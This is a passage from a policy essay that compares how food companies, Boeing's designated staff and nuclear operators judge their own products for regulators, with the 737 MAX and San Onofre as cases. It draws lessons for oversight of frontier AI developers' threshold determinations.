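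The proposal would increase the FDA's knowledge of ingredients much more than its power to block them. A company would have to describe the ingredient, its use, how much people are likely to eat and the evidence of safety. The company could sell the ingredient before and during the FDA's review, which could last up to 360 days. For ingredients already on the market, companies would have a year to file a shorter notice without the safety data. In October, FDA officials repeated that the rule would preserve the exemption from approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*).

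The penalty is also mild. A company that failed to notify the FDA could keep selling its ingredient, according to Mondaq's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026), but the agency might examine that ingredient sooner. It could do so only if it learned that the ingredient existed. Lawyers also doubt that the agency has the legal authority to require notices. If the FDA finalises the rule, companies will have 18 months to comply after it takes effect. Companies would still make the decisions themselves, though the FDA would see many more of them.

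### Aircraft makers' staff who act for the regulator

An airliner's design needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the agency lets manufacturers' employees make many of the necessary findings on its behalf. At Boeing, a unit of designated employees does this work, and Boeing pays their salaries. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to this unit, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General.

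Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board and led to a worldwide grounding that lasted 20 months (NBC San Diego). In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the sensor indicated that it was pointing too high.

Boeing had made a judgment much like a threshold determination about this software. A manufacturer has to rate how serious each possible failure would be, and the rating sets how rare the failure must be. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major.

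The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by simulating the nose-down movement without the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share that result with the FAA.

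Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, so that it could act at lower speeds and move the tail further. The Inspector General found that the company had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing this change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA could have overruled Boeing's judgment, but it lacked the information that would have given it a reason to.

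In February 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General published a further report, on weaknesses in certification and delegation. According to AVweb's summary, the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but limits in the FAA's guidance and procedures still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The guidance did not properly cover new technology added to an old aircraft design. An auditor who checked only whether everyone had followed the procedure, which is largely what Illinois will ask auditors of AI developers to do, might have found little wrong with the certification of the MAX.

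The watchdog also found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approve designs and was short of engineers (Bloomberg's *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*). The FAA accepted all 14 of the watchdog's recommendations.

According to investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing also "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests run by the FAA. The tests measured how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, and the FAA ran them as part of deciding whether the MAX could fly again. An independent test is less useful if the company being tested can influence the people taking part.

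Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but limited it. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit. It may not delegate certain findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. Manufacturers must also tell the agency about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. A company that knowingly hides such information can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and the law bars supervisors from putting improper pressure on the unit's members.

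The first of these changes gives the regulator a say in who judges, and the second requires it to examine the kind of assumption that Boeing got wrong. The state laws on frontier AI have no equivalent of either. A similar rule for AI might let a developer run its own tests but require an outsider to check beforehand whether the test set-up would reveal the model's full ability.

The FAA could also take back work it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAXs, and it returned part of that task only in September 2025. Boeing also faced criminal consequences. In January 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and victims' families.

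### Nuclear operators who decide whether to ask permission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves a reactor's design when it grants the licence, but operators keep changing their plants for decades. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 lets the operator decide whether a change needs the NRC's approval first. This decision also affects the public, because an application to amend the licence leads to a public notice and a chance to request a hearing.

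The operator compares the proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, a long document that describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand. The text of the rule, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lists eight criteria. If a change meets any one of them, the operator must apply for an amendment:

- The first four concern accidents and equipment failures that the report already covers. They apply if the change would make one more than minimally more likely, or its consequences more than minimally worse.
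- Another two apply if the change could cause a new type of accident, or an equipment failure with a different result from any in the report.
- One applies if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
- The last applies if the operator departs from the methods of calculation that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

The last criterion is unusual because it covers the test as well as the result. An operator cannot simply switch to a more lenient calculation and report that the risk has stayed the same. It may change part of a method only if the results are essentially the same or more cautious, and it may adopt a different method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended use. AI developers have no such restriction when they change their tests or reinterpret their thresholds.

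A nuclear plant operator that decides a change needs no approval must write down its reasons. It has to send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every two years and keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. NRC inspectors can read the full evaluation. An AI developer has to publish or file some summaries, but no American inspector regularly visits to compare them with the underlying evidence.

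### The San Onofre steam generators

The best-known dispute over this rule concerns San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, needed to replace four ageing steam generators, which are heat exchangers in which radioactive water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The new ones, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had 9,727 tubes each instead of 9,350 and weighed about 24 tons more. Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it planned to make the replacement under 50.59. It then concluded that the replacement itself needed no licence amendment, though some related changes to the plant's technical specifications did.

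On 31 January 2012, about a year after Edison installed the new generators in Unit 3, one of them leaked. The leak was tiny, and the estimated radiation dose to a member of the public was about one two-millionth of the annual limit. But tubes were rubbing against each other and wearing out much too fast, and eight of them later failed pressure tests. Edison never restarted the reactors and closed the plant for good in June 2013.

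NRC inspectors had already reviewed Edison's evaluation for Unit 2 in 2009, when they chose it as one of 35 items in a routine inspection, and had found no problem. After the leak, NRC specialists read the same file and found inadequately supported conclusions, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). Edison's initial screening had omitted changes to at least 14 of the methods described in the safety analysis report. The Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right in 2009.

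Edison also switched from one computer program to another and treated this as a change within an existing method. The NRC held that it was a new method and recorded a minor violation, but decided that Edison had not needed an amendment because the NRC had approved the new program for "similar" uses at other plants. The Inspector General objected that the rule requires approval for the "intended" use. A regulator can also read a rule loosely. Still, Edison received an official answer to its reading, with published reasons, whereas OpenAI never received one for its reading of its framework after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

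NRC officials disagreed about whether outside approval would have prevented the failure. A former deputy head of the regional office told the Inspector General that Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the agency would not have approved the design. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) presents the staff's view that the problems with Edison's evaluation were "tangential" to the cause. A design error had made conditions inside the generators harsher than anyone expected. Edison did not know about the error, so applying the eight criteria honestly would not have revealed it.

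The staff were right that the rule is not meant to check designs, and Edison's more serious violation was its failure to verify this one. But if Edison had applied for approval, more of the NRC's own engineers would have looked at the file before the generators were installed, though they might have missed the error too. When an operator judges that it doesn't need approval, others lose a chance to find what it overlooked. The same can happen when a developer honestly places a model below a threshold but is wrong for reasons it cannot see.

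### How much the inspectors can read

Reactor operators carry out about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year nationwide, or roughly 480 per reactor. Only about five of those 480 are full evaluations against the eight criteria, because the operator decides earlier that the rest do not need one. If San Onofre was typical, its two reactors produced nearly 2,900 decisions in the three years between inspections, so a sample of 35 covers about one in 80 of them.

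The operators' written reports did not fill the gap. The Inspector General examined NRC project managers' reviews of 21 updates to plants' safety reports. Five reviews met the 90-day deadline, and nine took more than a year. The managers were also supposed to consider operators' summaries of changes made without approval, but only two reviews mentioned them. Two managers called the work a low priority. California's emergency office could have the same trouble with the summaries that AI developers send it if its staff lack the time or skill to read them.

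The NRC now plans to let operators judge more for themselves. Its proposal of 1 July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let an operator use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in risk is minimal. An operator could also change its calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved its programme for checking such methods. The agency argues that the present rule discourages operators from adopting better computer models. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that a final version should reach the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

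The case for the change is reasonable, because computer modelling has improved greatly since the NRC last rewrote the criteria in 1999. But the agency would rely more on operators while it is losing experienced staff. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. One commissioner told Congress that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

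### The regimes side by side

| Who judges | Power to overrule | Access to records | Duty to report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food company, today | The FDA can declare an ingredient an unapproved additive once it learns of it | Limited unless the FDA suspects serious harm | None | Recall, seizure or a court order |
| Food company, under the 2026 proposal | As today | The notice, with safety data for new ingredients | Notice to the FDA, without waiting for a reply | For not notifying, a higher priority for later review |
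| Aircraft maker's designated staff | The FAA can reject a finding, take back delegated work or ground the aircraft | Wide, but the FAA has to know what to ask for | Safety-critical information, since the 2020 law | Up to $1 million per knowing violation, loss of delegation, prosecution |
| Nuclear operator | The NRC can require an amendment or keep the plant shut | Full written evaluations, open to inspectors | Summary at least every two years | Violations graded by seriousness, fines, loss of licence |
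| AI developer in California | Nobody can reverse the finding, but the Attorney General can sue | No routine inspection | Summaries at release and for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |

AI developers in California are most like food companies under the FDA's proposal, because they have to disclose more than before but still make the decision themselves. The European Commission's powers over AI models are more like those of the FAA and NRC.

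Regulators' powers alone did not prevent the failures at Boeing and San Onofre. The FAA could have rejected Boeing's rating of MCAS but did not have the important facts. The NRC had the file and could have demanded an amendment from Edison, but it did not examine the file closely enough. A law that let a regulator overrule AI developers would probably achieve little unless the regulator had enough specialists to read the evidence and developers had to point out what had changed.

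### Where frontier AI differs

Nuclear and aviation regulators can check a company's judgment against an existing baseline or limit. The NRC has an approved safety analysis for each plant, so an inspector can check whether a change makes an accident more likely than that document allows. A developer's previous model cannot serve as this baseline, because a new one is meant to be more capable. Aviation also has numerical limits, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No regulator has set a comparable figure for a model that helps with cyberattacks, and evaluators have not settled how to measure it. METR, for instance, could not get a robust estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete.

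The AI case also moved much faster. Edison told the NRC of its plan more than three years before it began installing the first new generator. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after announcing that it might be Critical, so inspections every three years, like the NRC's, would come far too late.

American AI developers hold no licence that a regulator could withdraw. By contrast, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, and the San Onofre nuclear plant needed the NRC's agreement to restart. Food companies do not need a licence to sell a GRAS ingredient either, but the FDA can have it taken off the shelves. If someone steals a model or its developer publishes it for anyone to download, no agency can recall every copy. That makes a mistaken finding that a model has not crossed a threshold harder to correct than a mistake about a steam generator.

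Failures are also easier to notice in the older industries than in AI. Instruments at San Onofre detected a leak far too small to hurt anyone, and the operators shut the reactor down. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack has a strong reason to hide it, so the developer might never learn that it had underestimated the model.

### What the famous cases leave out

Tara flour, MCAS and San Onofre are well known because something went wrong. A food ingredient that a company correctly judged safe does not make the news. Of the 65 American plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced theirs under 50.59 by 2014, and six had done so after obtaining an amendment. After San Onofre, NRC staff reviewed inspection results from other large replacements and concluded that the rule was still adequate. Even in its report on the MAX, the DOT Office of Inspector General credited the FAA with a historically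 excellent safety record, and the FAA has relied on manufacturers' staff for decades.

These figures do not show that self-judgment works either. If one in every thousand of the nuclear industry's 49,000 yearly decisions were wrong, that would be 49 mistakes a year. Most would involve minor changes that never cause an accident, and nobody might ever find them. Even Edison's decision looked sound to the inspectors in 2009.

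NRC inspectors choose the cases that seem riskiest rather than a random sample. This is a sensible way to look for danger with few staff, but the results cannot show how often operators are wrong overall. To learn this about AI developers, a regulator would have to re-examine a random sample of threshold determinations, including those on models the public has never heard of.
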